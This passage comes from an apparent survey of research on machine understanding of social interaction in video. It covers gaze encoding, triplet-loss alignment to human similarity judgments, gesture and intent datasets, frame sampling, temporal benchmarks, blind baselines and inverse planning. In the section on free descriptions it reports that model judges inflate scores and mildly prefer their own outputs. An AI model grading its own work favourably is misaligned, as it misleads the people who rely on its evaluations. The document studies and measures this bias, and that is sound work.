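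Training an image network together with a language model can weaken what it encodes about gaze. Tahboub, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialFusion*, compared the image networks inside three small vision-language models with the same networks before that training. After the training, the average error in locating where a person is looking was 31 per cent higher in one model, 29 per cent higher in another and only 2 per cent higher in the third. Their own system leaves the image network unchanged and trains a small connection to the language model. This system did better on every measure when trained on gaze, gestures, facial expressions and social relationships together than when trained on each task alone, whereas the three existing models each did worse on some.

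### Learning which clips are alike

Qin and Isik supplied the missing information by hand. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) instead trained networks on people's judgments of similarity. They showed 245 participants three of the 250 clips at a time, told them to focus on what the people in the clips were doing, and asked which clip was the odd one out. Each of the 49,484 answers indicates only that two clips are more like each other than like the third, with no labels such as "comforting".

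Their method, behavioural geometric supervision, adjusts a network until the distances between its embeddings match these judgments. Let i and j be the two clips that the viewer kept together and k the odd one out. The triplet loss is

L = max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2)

where d is the distance between two embeddings, which is zero when they point in the same direction. Suppose clip i shows a woman comforting a friend on a sofa, j a father comforting a child in a park, and k two people on a sofa who ignore each other. A viewer picks k. A network that relies on furniture puts i closer to k. The numbers below are invented.

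| State of the network | d(i, j) | d(i, k) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups the two sofas | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Groups the comforters, but only just | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Groups the comforters clearly | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

The 0.2 is a margin that keeps the loss above zero until the odd clip is clearly further away, so the network can't satisfy the judgment with only a tiny difference in distance.

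Because the triplet loss looks at three clips at a time, it does little to control the overall arrangement. A second, global loss takes 24 clips, measures the distances between them, and compares these with the distances that people's answers imply:

L_global = −correlation(model distances, human distances)

This loss falls as the two sets of distances agree more closely. Training minimises a weighted sum of both losses and changes less than 2 per cent of the network's parameters. One network reached 0.158 on the measure in the next table when trained with the triplet loss alone, 0.131 with the global loss alone, and 0.165 with both.

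Garcia and Isik tested the result on 50 clips not used in training. The score is the squared rank correlation between the network's similarities and people's. V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 are video networks trained to predict parts of unlabelled footage.

| Source of the similarities | Score |
|---|---|
| Best caption embeddings | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2 before tuning | 0.087 |
| V-JEPA 2 after tuning | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 before tuning | 0.058 |
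| V-JEPA 2.1 after tuning | 0.165 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 tuned on caption similarities | 0.123 |
| Ceiling set by the consistency of people's judgments | 0.213 |

The tuned V-JEPA 2 thus gets about four fifths of the way to the ceiling. The ceiling is low, partly because only 368 test triplets covered 637 pairs of clips. Whether tuning helps also depends on the measure. It raised this score for CLIP and for another network, VideoMAE, but both then picked the same odd one out as people slightly less often, by about six answers out of 368 for CLIP and eight for VideoMAE. These drops may be due to chance, and so may some of the smaller gains.

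The row for caption similarities is a control for language distillation, the possibility that tuning merely teaches a video network what a caption would have contained. The researchers kept the network, losses and settings the same but replaced people's answers with odd-one-out choices calculated from the captions. The score rose much less, which rules out the explanation that any sensible set of similarities would have worked as well and makes it unlikely that transfer from captions produced the whole gain. But a network that copies captions is unlikely to beat the captions' own score of 0.134, so the control provides little evidence about what richer descriptions might achieve.

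A further analysis splits the tuned network's score into a part that the captions also predict and a part that they don't. For V-JEPA 2.1, tuning raised the part shared with the captions from 0.03 to 0.11 and the other part from 0.02 to 0.04. Most of the gain was therefore information that people had also put into the captions, although the network got it from the video.

The tuned network also did better on the moving shapes, which have no faces or furniture. With a simple classifier trained on top, V-JEPA 2.1 correctly classified 55 per cent of the relations as friendly, neutral or adversarial before tuning and 81 per cent afterwards. Garcia and Isik say this matches human performance, for which they cite about 83 per cent, but the newer human figure of 89 per cent suggests that a gap remains. Still, a gain of 26 points on material so unlike the training clips is good evidence that the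 network learned something about interaction and not just which settings go together.

The model learned the perceptions of a narrow group of viewers. All 245 came through a US university platform, and their average age was 19.5. Pooling their answers also removes their disagreements, so a clip that half the viewers saw as teasing and half as bullying ends up somewhere in between.

### What a movement is for

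In *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement*, Lin, Flanigan and Munir (2026) tried to label the purpose of a movement directly, which similarity judgments don't do. Their dataset, DUET, has 14,400 recordings of 12 interactions between two people, which they sorted using a 1969 scheme by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen.

| Function | What it does | Examples in DUET |
|---|---|---|
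| Emblem | Conveys a fixed, culturally learned meaning | Waving someone in, thumbs up |
| Illustrator | Clarifies what the person is saying | Pointing, showing a measurement |
| Regulator | Manages turns in a conversation | Nodding, holding the palms out |
| Adaptor | Soothes or occupies the person who does it | Scratching one's hair |
| Affect display | Expresses an emotion | Laughing, crossing the arms, hugging |

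As in Gonzalez and Feldman's experiment, the reason to film both people is that one person's response can help show what the other's gesture meant. Waving someone in can look much like raising a palm to pause a conversation, but the other person approaches only after the wave.

The best of six existing systems used the positions of people's joints in three dimensions. It correctly named 41.6 per cent of the 12 interactions when tested on people it had not seen, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. The systems that used ordinary video reached at most 17.9 per cent, partly because one person often blocked the view of the other. However, the skeleton lacked the hand detail that distinguishes a thumbs up from a raised palm.

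Lin, Flanigan and Munir then trained a network to predict the function from the movement. In three runs with all 12 interactions, it was right 46 to 55 per cent of the time. They regard this as a step from recognising actions to inferring intent. But DUET gives each interaction only one function, so crossed arms are always labelled an affect display, even if the person is cold. The labels therefore can't be used to test whether a system distinguishes two purposes of the same movement. In the same runs, the first stage of their system named the interaction correctly 55 to 65 per cent of the time, so looking up its function in the table above would have worked at least as well as predicting it. The participants also acted on request, at three places on one university campus, and someone told to laugh may not move like someone who is amused.

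All these recordings have just two people in them, so no system had to work out who was interacting with whom. For *SocialGesture*, Cao, Virupaksha and colleagues collected 9,889 clips of groups, mostly people playing social games such as Werewolf. They labelled four gestures, defining each by the intention behind it. Pointing directs attention to something, showing presents an object for others to look at, giving offers an object to someone, and reaching expresses a wish to have one. An outstretched arm can belong to any of the four. Giving counts as giving even if nobody takes the object, so the label doesn't depend on what happens later.

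The best video classifier correctly identified which of the four gestures a person was making in 56.2 per cent of clips, and in 64.7 per cent when the researchers cropped the clip to that person. Cropping helps find the right arm in a crowd, but it can cut out the person the gesture is addressed to. Vision-language models had particular trouble identifying the gesture's target, whether a person or an object. Given several marked regions, the best of them picked the target 29.4 per cent of the time, against 18.9 per cent by chance. These models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and fine-tuning one of them raised its score on this task from 9.6 to 51.3 per cent.

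### What three silent seconds leave out

More recent tests suggest that models are still better at recognising an interaction when its signs are visible. On *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark of interactions in video, models did better on physical contact and mutual support than on interactions that depend on thoughts or feelings. They also did worse on competitive and antagonistic actions than on cooperative ones. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, Weiner and Korpan (2026) tested a model built for robots on real encounters between people and robots. It was better than an older general model at judging whether the robot had made an error, but worse at detailed judgments of social attributes. Weiner and Korpan think that judging social attributes may require more inference about a person's inner state, though the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

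Most of the methods described here can't identify motives, because their training data doesn't contain them. People rated how much two others seemed to communicate, or judged which clips looked alike, but nobody asked the people in the clips what they were doing. The 12 numbers could be nearly identical for the soldier handing out food and the one at the checkpoint. Garcia and Isik give the example of friends boxing for fun and strangers fighting in anger. Viewers may be able to tell the two apart from faces and how hard the punches land. If they can't, the evidence they need may be a minute earlier, when the friends put on their gloves, or in what the people are shouting, which a silent clip leaves out.

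## How video-language models turn footage into descriptions

Unlike a classifier, a video-language model can respond to questions about footage. If asked why two men are hitting each other, it may answer that they are sparring, since they wear gloves and one has just helped the other up. This answer reads like an observation, but it may come largely from what the model learned about gyms in training.

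### From frames to words

According to *Social Caption* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026), a video-language model usually has a vision encoder, a language model and a module that connects the two. These parts produce an answer in four steps.

1. Software picks frames from the video, often one per second.
2. The vision encoder, in some models CLIP, turns each frame into lists of numbers.
3. The connecting module converts these into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text, and puts them next to the tokens of the question.
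4. The language model writes the answer one token at a time.

Many open models take no sound, so researchers often add a transcript of the speech. The probability of an answer made up of the tokens w₁, w₂ and so on is

P(answer | frames, question) = P(w₁ | frames, question) × P(w₂ | w₁, frames, question) × …

Every factor includes the frames, but they may have little effect. If the question alone makes a word very likely, the model may write it whatever the frames show. The probabilities a model assigns to words from text alone are called its language prior.

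A video-language model can use its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so it can write that the woman at the edge of the street is trying to stop a cab and that the cab already has a passenger. It can also use general knowledge. In *Language-driven Description Generation and Common Sense Reasoning for Video Action Recognition*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2025) added such knowledge to a system that still chose from fixed labels. Vision networks proposed objects and activities for each frame, such as bread, a plate and "holding some food". A language model combined the proposals into a sentence, a step that tends to drop candidates that make no sense together. It then wrote a second sentence guessing what the person would do next, such as make a sandwich. A classifier used the image and both sentences to choose a label, and the researchers report that the sentences improved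 recognition in cluttered indoor videos. Making a sandwich is a reasonable guess in most kitchens, but the person may be clearing the table.

### How sampling can miss the deciding moment

Each video frame uses some of the limited number of tokens a model can process at once. If each frame becomes 200 tokens, a model with room for 32,000 tokens, like several that Mathur and colleagues tested, can take at most 160 frames, with no room left for the question. Long videos therefore have to be represented with fewer frames or with less detail in each frame.

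In a five-minute recording of an auction, a visitor might bid by lifting an arm for half a second. If the model samples evenly spaced frames and the bid comes at a random moment, the chance that at least one frame shows it is the bid's duration divided by the time between frames, up to a maximum of one.

| Sampling | Frames | Gap | Chance that a frame shows the raised arm | Frames that show it, at most |
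|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 frames in all | 32 | 9.4 seconds | 5% | 1 |
| One per second | 300 | 1 second | 50% | 1 |
| Two per second | 600 | 0.5 seconds | 100% | 1 |
| Five per second | 1,500 | 0.2 seconds | 100% | 3 |

A sample of 32 frames will probably miss the raised arm and show the auctioneer pointing at someone who appears not to have moved. Sampling two frames per second always catches the arm, but a single frame doesn't show whether it rose quickly or slowly during a yawn.

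In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of frames affects scores on 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. Using more than 32 frames improved scores by at least five percentage points on 18 of them, and on nine the scores were still rising at 600 frames. But in a separate test of a small open model, 11 benchmarks benefited more from higher resolution than from denser sampling, while three showed the reverse.

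### Order and motion

Even a model that receives the right frames may ignore their order. The simplest check is to give it one frame, or all the frames shuffled, and see whether its score drops. Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) did this in *Lost in Time* with MVBench, a popular test of understanding change over time, and the scores barely fell. Many questions needed only one frame, and others had wrong options that were implausible. For example, a model asked how the scene changed in a video that moves from a prison to a bus could rule out "From work to the gym" without knowing which scene came first.

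In their replacement, TVBench, the wrong answer is "from the bus to prison". Both scenes occur in the video, so only their order distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Tarsier-34B, one of the best video models at the time.

| Input | MVBench | TVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Question only | 35.7 | 34.4 |
| One frame | 45.1 | 35.0 |
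| Shuffled video | 61.2 | 38.0 |
| Reversed video | 67.7 | 27.2 |
| Normal video | 67.6 | 55.5 |

Playing the videos backwards made no difference to scores on MVBench but pushed them below chance on TVBench. A model that follows the order of events should score below chance on reversed videos, because it picks the answer that matches the reversed order. In the reversed clip, the prisoner goes from the bus to the prison, and that answer is marked wrong.

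Most video models of 2024 scored close to chance on TVBench, and the best result in the original study was 55.5 per cent. In November 2026 the researchers added newer models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 87.4 per cent, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 86.7 per cent. Two years earlier, researchers had reported that models could not follow order and direction in short clips. The leading models have thus largely overcome this problem.

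A stricter kind of test uses pairs of nearly identical videos. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, the Minimal Video Pairs benchmark. Both videos in a pair come with the same question but have opposite answers, and a model scores only if it gets both right. Guessing succeeds on 25 per cent of pairs, while people scored 92.9 per cent and the best open model of 2025 scored 40.2 per cent.

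*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) doubled the requirement to four correct answers. It pairs similar videos, such as one of a person shaking a cup and one of the same person holding it still, and asks the same two questions about both. Each question has a different correct answer for each video, and guessing gets all four right about 6 per cent of the time. People got all four right for 98.2 per cent of pairs, Gemini 3 Pro for 48.2 per cent and GPT-5 for 46.3 per cent. GPT-5 answered 77.3 per cent of the individual questions correctly, but guessing would get half of them right. Without any video, it solved 1.5 per cent of pairs, which is below chance because a model that answers without the video tends to give the same answer to a question both times, and one of the two must be wrong.

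TimeBlind also shows that sparse sampling explains only part of the gap. Going from one frame per second to five raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 56.2 per cent, but at ten it fell back to 49.7. Both leading models did worst on how an action unfolds, such as its speed or force, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.3 per cent and GPT-5 scored 32.4. This weakness directly affects how well they recognise what an action means, as with the friends boxing for fun. However, these models date from 2025, and the jump on TVBench suggests that current ones would do better.

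Pairs can also serve as training data. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) describes a method that puts two videos with similar scenes but different events in the same training step. Because the scenery is nearly the same and the answers differ, the model cannot reduce its error on both videos by learning the scenery.

### Answers that need no video

A blind baseline is the score of a model that receives the question and the answer options but no footage. Cores and colleagues found that one reason such scores can be high is that the same answer is correct for many of the questions. In MVBench's task of counting repeated actions, the correct answer was "3" for 90 of 200 questions. Given only the text, GPT-4o answered "3" 88 times and scored 44.0 per cent, while the best video model scored 46.5 per cent.

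Song and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in 115 video benchmarks. They define how exploitable a benchmark is as

ε = accuracy of the best shortcut − chance

and count the benchmark as broken when

ε ≥ accuracy with the full video − chance − 5 percentage points

Chance cancels out of the comparison, so a benchmark fails when any shortcut scores within five points of a model given the full video. If a model scores 70 per cent with the video and a blind one scores 66, the benchmark fails, even though both scores are far above chance. By this standard, 35 of the 115 benchmarks failed against shortcuts that worked without using any video frames. The failure rate was 19 per cent for benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34 per cent for those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now write or polish many of the questions, leave traces of the answer in the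 text.

They then assembled 840 of the hardest questions that survived screening. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The models marked "with tools" can jump to a moment in the video or enlarge part of a frame, while Molmo2-8B, the best open model, gets a fixed set of frames.

| | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3 | 18.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5 | 20.7 |
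| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 56.8 | 21.3 |
| People | 55.0 | 17.5 |
| Molmo2-8B, fixed frames | 19.0 | 4.8 |

The leading models now depend mostly on the video for their scores, and they outscore the human volunteers. The tools also ease the sampling problem, since a model can go back to the half-second before the auctioneer pointed. Claude Opus 5 checked the answer key, so the key may favour its interpretations, but GPT-6 Astra still scored higher. The open models scored low partly because Song and colleagues had used two small open models to remove questions that were too easy. The questions test perception, time, space and reasoning, so success on them doesn't establish that a model understands relationships or customs.

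Language priors are harder to measure in social scenes, because what people say is evidence as well as what they do. Social-IQ 2.0 has one-minute videos of people interacting, with four-option questions such as why an audience is laughing. Mathur and colleagues gave a language model without vision the questions, options and transcripts, and it got 64.6 per cent right. LongVA, a video-language model built on the same language model, got 65.4 per cent with the frames added, but the difference could be chance. Qwen2-VL, which represents the video as a continuous stream instead of a series of stills, got 72.0 per cent.

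The text-only model's score of 64.6 per cent, sometimes treated as a measure of guessing, also reflects what the model learned from the transcripts. Reading that a man apologised and a woman said "it's fine" provides information about the scene, which a model that only picks the most plausible of four motives does not have. Testing the model without transcripts would show how much of its score came from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.2 per cent without transcripts and 82.1 with them, against about 85 for people, so it needed the dialogue much less than smaller models did. It is uncertain how much of its score came from the pictures, because the comparison did not include its accuracy with neither pictures nor transcripts.

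*Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) uses wrong answers to detect when models rely on prior expectations about long videos. Each of its 320 questions includes an incorrect option that looks right to anyone who has only read the question or watched one striking clip. If a model picks that option, we can infer which shortcut it probably took.

Language can also outweigh what a model sees when the model has to act. In *Belief Without Behavior* (August 2026), Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf put two model-controlled agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one containing money. One agent knew which box held the money and had to guide or mislead the other by moving, looking, changing its expression and sometimes speaking. MiniCPM-8B's signals hardly changed when the researchers replaced the agents' view with a blank image or added a picture of the other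 agent's face. In the cooperative games, InternVL-8B pointed to the right box more clearly when its view was blank.

The agents' prompts also described object positions and the emotional state in words, so the agents could partly do without the picture. That may explain MiniCPM-8B's result, but not InternVL-8B's, because a redundant picture should not make performance worse. The study covers one game and open models of at most 15 billion parameters, and it has no human baseline. It shows that the problem exists in small models but does not measure how common it is in large ones.

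### Choosing what is visible over what fits

Even when a model processes a scene in detail, it can choose the wrong action because someone else in view is doing it. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EgoGapBench*, first noticed this in a pilot with EgoNormia, a test in which a model sees a scene from a participant's viewpoint and picks the appropriate next action. They took 543 questions with other people in view and changed only the fifth answer option.

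| Fifth option | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o chose it | Gemini 3 Flash correct | Gemini 3 Flash chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None of the above" | 56.7 | 11.0 | 66.9 | 2.6 |
| An action from another video | 57.5 | 10.1 | 62.6 | 9.8 |
| An action seen in this video | 42.4 | 35.0 | 32.4 | 51.6 |

Adding an unrelated action as an option did little harm, so the extra option itself was not the problem. In this pilot, someone else was performing the misleading action, whereas with background bias the setting suggests an action that nobody is performing.

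One objection is that copying others is often right. If everyone at a table is clearing plates, a guest may reasonably join in. The main benchmark avoids this problem by using actions that only one person can do at a time. For example, an image taken from behind home plate puts the viewer in the umpire's position, so the correct action is to lean forward and judge the pitch. Holding the bat ready is wrong because the batter is already doing it.

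GPT-5.4, the best model tested, answered 66.1 per cent of these questions correctly, while a human annotator answered 94.5 per cent of a 200-question sample correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 per cent when the right answer was to watch or wait, but only 50.9 per cent when the right answer was to act. In the four-option questions, GPT-4o chose another person's action 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choice, but the newer GPT-5.4 did so only 21.5 per cent of the time. The size of the remaining gap between GPT-5.4 and humans is uncertain because the images are stills and the human baseline comes from one person.

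Training on first-person footage lowered the average score of five open models from 29.9 to 18.2 per cent, perhaps because such footage usually shows the camera wearer's hands and a model can learn to rely on them. Training on questions in the benchmark's own format raised the score of one model, Qwen3.5, from 29.0 to 75.2 per cent. The model then copied other people far less, but more often chose actions that were impossible from the viewer's position, such as fielding a ball from the spectators' seats.

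### Judging a free description

Multiple-choice questions supply the possible answers, so they don't test whether a model would mention the important thing unprompted. In *Social Caption*, Mathur and colleagues had models describe the Social-IQ 2.0 videos freely. Two people rated each description from 1 to 5 on six aspects, for a maximum score of 30. Four aspects cover the setting, the individuals, the topic and relationships, and the emotional and power dynamics. The other two reward detail and following the instructions, so a description can earn a third of the points from these two even if its details are unimportant, such as the colour of a coat.

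Describing footage was a different skill from answering questions about it. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 68.4 per cent on the multiple-choice questions with transcripts, close to the 70.0 per cent scored by the related model Qwen2.5-VL. Human raters gave their descriptions 14.8 and 23.2 points, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions received the highest score, 26.1.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the researchers also used models to rate the descriptions. The table compares average scores for three of the models that wrote them.

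| Description by | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | InternVL3-8B as judge | InternVL3-78B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| InternVL2 | 23.1 | 21.8 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 21.8 | 23.4 | 29.6 | 28.7 |

InternVL3-8B scored its own descriptions almost eight points higher than people did. Mathur and colleagues report mild self-preference, but that can't fully explain the gap, since all three judges ranked InternVL3-8B above InternVL2, while people ranked InternVL2 higher. Near-perfect scores also leave little room to measure improvement in a better model.

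Mathur and colleagues are more optimistic, because on a simplified two-way scale the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The judges also gave low marks to descriptions of a different video. But a two-way scale hides the inflation shown in the table, and a mismatched video is an easy error to spot. A harder test would change one fact in a good description, such as which of two people apologised. They advise using the judges' scores to compare models, not as absolute measures.

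Language-model judges were also a problem in earlier work. Cores and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 grade the same answers to open questions about videos, and the resulting accuracies sometimes differed by more than 20 points. In one case, a model that had seen no video answered with a general list of desert plants, and GPT-3.5 gave the answer full marks.

### Noticing danger as it develops

Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, compared current models with people who watched exactly the same frames, which rules out frame sampling as an explanation for the difference between them. The footage came mostly from dashboard cameras. In each trial, six models and three people saw 31 frames covering five seconds, said whether to issue a warning now and rated the risk. The main measure compares the risk rating one second before the marked start of the danger with the rating half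 a second after it. A rise counts as 1, no change as 0.5 and a fall as 0, so an average of 0.5 means the rater did not tell the two moments apart.

People averaged 0.73. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.06 lower, about level with the weakest of the three people, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.14 lower. Claude Opus 5.5 often warned too soon. A second before the danger began, it warned on 57 per cent of clips, compared with 25 per cent for people. Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL often failed to warn of an imminent accident. Half a second before the accident, it warned on 19 per cent of clips, compared with 84 per cent for people.

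Vasileva also used video-editing software to erase the road user who caused the danger in 207 clips. Where the erasure worked, warnings just before impact fell by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. The models were therefore responding at least partly to that road user and not just to the rest of the scene, although some still gave warnings for edited clips in which a person saw nothing that required action.

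A warning given before the marked start of the danger is not always a false alarm. In 29 per cent of the clips in the largest group, most human raters had already warned before that point. A scooter crossing ahead was enough to make them warn, while the annotators who knew how the clip ended had marked the danger as starting later.

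## How intentions, accidents and causes are inferred

Two people each take a wallet from a park bench and walk away. One put it there a minute ago to look for a bus ticket, while the other has never seen it before and means to keep it. A system that labelled each clip "picking up a wallet" would be correct both times. To tell the two apart, an observer has to infer what people want from what they do.

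### From an action back to a goal

The standard formal account of this step is inverse planning, which the cognitive scientist Chris Baker and colleagues set out in 2009. As *AutoToM* (2025) explains, it assumes that people act rationally, so a model can predict how someone with a given goal would behave. The observer then runs the model in reverse and asks which goal best explains the behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

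P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The likelihood is how often somebody with that goal would act this way, and the last factor, the prior, is how likely the goal was before the observer saw the action.

Suppose that one in twenty people who take a wallet from a bench are stealing it, and that this person glances around first. Thieves do so 60 per cent of the time and everyone else 10 per cent. With these invented numbers,

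P(theft | glance) = (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 0.24

A thief is six times as likely to glance around as an innocent person. Even so, someone who picks up a wallet and glances around is still about three times as likely to be innocent as to be a thief, because few people who pick up wallets are thieves. If the person doesn't glance around, the probability of theft falls to 2 per cent.

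What happened earlier changes the prior, and the same glance then leads to very different conclusions.

| What the observer saw earlier | Prior for theft | After the glance |
|---|---|---|
| This person put the wallet on the bench | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Somebody else left the wallet and walked off | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The setting also affects the prior probability of theft, which is lower for a bench in a private garden than for one in a station full of pickpockets. A clip that starts with the reach omits the earlier event that determines which row of the table applies. Priors can also reflect prejudice, since a system that has learned to associate theft with one part of town will assign a higher probability of theft to the same glance there.

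The answer also depends on which goals the observer considers. An honest finder may look around for the owner as often as a thief looks around for witnesses. Suppose the prior is 0.90 for an owner and 0.05 each for a finder and a thief, and that owners glance around 10 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent. After one glance, theft has a probability of 0.20, the same as an honest find. Further glances cannot separate the two, but a different action might, such as walking up to a park keeper. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a planner that accumulates the likelihoods of successive actions under each goal and picks the goal with the highest total. A language model can supply the likelihoods, so nobody has to write down in advance how thieves behave.

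What an action means also depends on what the person believes. Someone who takes a stranger's black wallet, thinking it is their own, makes the same movement as a thief and leaves the owner without the wallet, but it isn't theft. In the full version of inverse planning, the likelihood of an action therefore depends on both the person's goal and their beliefs, and the observer has to infer the two together.

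### Tests of motives and accidents

Researchers began building large visual tests of this kind of inference around 2018, at first mostly from films. MovieGraphs (Vicol et al., 2018) describes thousands of film clips as graphs of the characters, their relationships, their interactions and often the reasons for those interactions. Predicting these reasons is one of several tasks the dataset supports, so it has no single score that shows progress over time.

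Visual Commonsense Reasoning followed in 2019, with 290,000 four-option questions about 110,000 film scenes. About 38 per cent of them ask "why" or "how", according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). A model first picks an answer and then, from four more options, the reason that justifies it, so guessing gets both right one time in sixteen. *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) compares models built specially for the test, of which the original got both right 43.1 per cent of the time and the best later one 53.3 per cent. Systems pretrained on much larger collections of images and text have since scored considerably higher.

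Picking a good reason is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of a question about why people are holding umbrellas, where the answer is that it is raining. A model can get this right from its language prior, without checking whether the street is wet.

Social-IQ, also from 2019, asks about intentions and feelings in videos with sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched people on its successor, Social-IQ 2.0. VisualCOMET (2020) uses still images and asks models to write what probably happened before, what each person intends now and what will happen next. Its scoring compares the output with sentences annotators wrote, so a plausible motive that no annotator thought of earns little credit.

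The Oops! dataset (Epstein, Chen and Vondrick, 2020) consists of "fail" videos from YouTube that show unintentional action. One of its tasks is to find the moment when things stop going to plan. *SPIKE-RL* (Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the 4,791 test videos as the percentage of answers that fall close enough to the marked moment.

| System | Within 0.25 seconds | Within 1 second |
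|---|---|---|
| Best baseline of 2020 | 36.6 | 65.3 |
| F2C2V (2022) | 39.5 | 69.5 |
| SPIKE-RL (2025) | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| People | 62.1 | 88.0 |

SPIKE-RL matches people on the stricter measure. Allowing a full second of error raises people's score by 26 points but SPIKE-RL's by only 6, so its misses tend to be large. Every test video contains a failure, so a model has to find when the fall happens but never has to decide whether somebody, like the diving footballer, fell on purpose.

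### Changing an explanation when new footage arrives

People often explain an event from part of the evidence and revise the explanation when they see more. In *Black Swan*, Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this, BlackSwanSuite, from 1,655 of the Oops! videos. They cut each video into the lead-up, the surprising event and the aftermath. An annotator watched the lead-up and wrote three predictions. After watching the aftermath, the annotator rejected the predictions that no longer fitted and wrote new explanations, then checked these against the event itself. The benchmark therefore records the hypotheses and whether later footage overturned them.

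In one video, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and the ornaments fly towards a woman. A model shown only the lead-up and the aftermath has to infer what happened in between. Every model tested failed one question about this video that depended on noticing that the woman, not the man, falls. The table gives percentage scores for GPT-4o, the best model overall, and for people.

| Task | GPT-4o | People |
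|---|---|---|
| Choose an explanation, event hidden | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| Accept or reject a hypothesis, event hidden | 62.4 | 85.3 |
| Choose a description, whole video shown | 79.3 | 95.3 |
| Accept or reject a hypothesis, whole video shown | 60.1 | 92.0 |

Seeing the event helped GPT-4o choose between descriptions, but did not help it judge whether a single hypothesis was true. The hypotheses in the last row may be harder because annotators wrote them after seeing how the video ended, but people still did better on them than on the earlier ones.

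To find the source of the errors, Chinchure and colleagues gave LLaVA-Video, an open model, written descriptions of the parts it could see. Its score with the event hidden rose from 58.6 to 65.0 per cent, and to 68.6 per cent when a person also described what had changed between the two parts. They conclude that models need better perception and comprehension. Inference appears to have been at least as large a problem, since the model remained about 21 points below people even when humans had described much of what was visible.

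Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from 71.8 to 77.1 per cent when the event was hidden and lowered it from 75.4 to 71.8 per cent when it wasn't. Each test had only 150 questions, so both changes could be due to chance. In one error, the prior outweighed the evidence, in the terms of inverse planning. GPT-4o assumed that the garbage truck in the video would pick up the garbage, as garbage trucks normally do, although the truck had malfunctioned.

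### Checking answers against a game

A film shows only one course of events, so nobody can check what would have happened if a character had acted differently. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose story branches according to the player's decisions. Each of the game's 32 chapters has a flowchart of its possible paths, and players have posted recordings of them. Language models selected clips and wrote questions, and the researchers checked the results and kept 532 questions. Each question comes with a clip, typically about a minute and a half long, a short background text and six possible answers. The researchers also changed the names (the android Connor became "Agent Alpha") to stop models from relying on what they had learned about the game in training.

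In one scene, Agent Alpha is negotiating with a suspect and can either send a police helicopter away or keep it overhead. If the clip shows him sending it away, the counterfactual question is what would have happened if he had refused, and the answer comes from the game's other branch. The answer to a question about causes is the earlier decision that led to a given outcome. For 56 per cent of the questions, the answer appears on the screen or in the flowchart. The others require a short derivation from the script. Most questions about intent are in this second group because the game seldom shows what a character wants.

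The table shows accuracy in per cent for people and two of the eight models.

| What the question asks | Questions | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a character intends | 74 | 93.2 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| What a character will do next | 78 | 88.5 | 74.4 | 66.7 |
| What a character feels | 120 | 90.8 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| How a relationship changes | 94 | 89.4 | 55.3 | 83.0 |
| What most players chose in a moral dilemma | 21 | 85.7 | 28.6 | 66.7 |
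| What would have happened otherwise | 50 | 88.0 | 50.0 | 62.0 |
| What earlier event caused an outcome | 95 | 86.3 | 55.8 | 70.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models recognise social cues fairly well but struggle with causes and alternatives. This is clearly true of GPT-4o, which correctly answered 78 per cent of the questions about intentions, behaviour and feelings but only 54 per cent of those about causes and counterfactuals. Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and 68 per cent, a difference that is not statistically significant. Part of GPT-4o's gap may come from its input, because it received 32 silent frames per clip, while Gemini 3 Pro received the whole video with sound. Silent frames can miss a spoken threat, or a brief on-screen message that a relationship has changed.

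Each of the five wrong options represents a different kind of mistake. The table applies them to a woman who takes a wallet from a bench because a friend asked her to fetch it.

| Type of wrong answer | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
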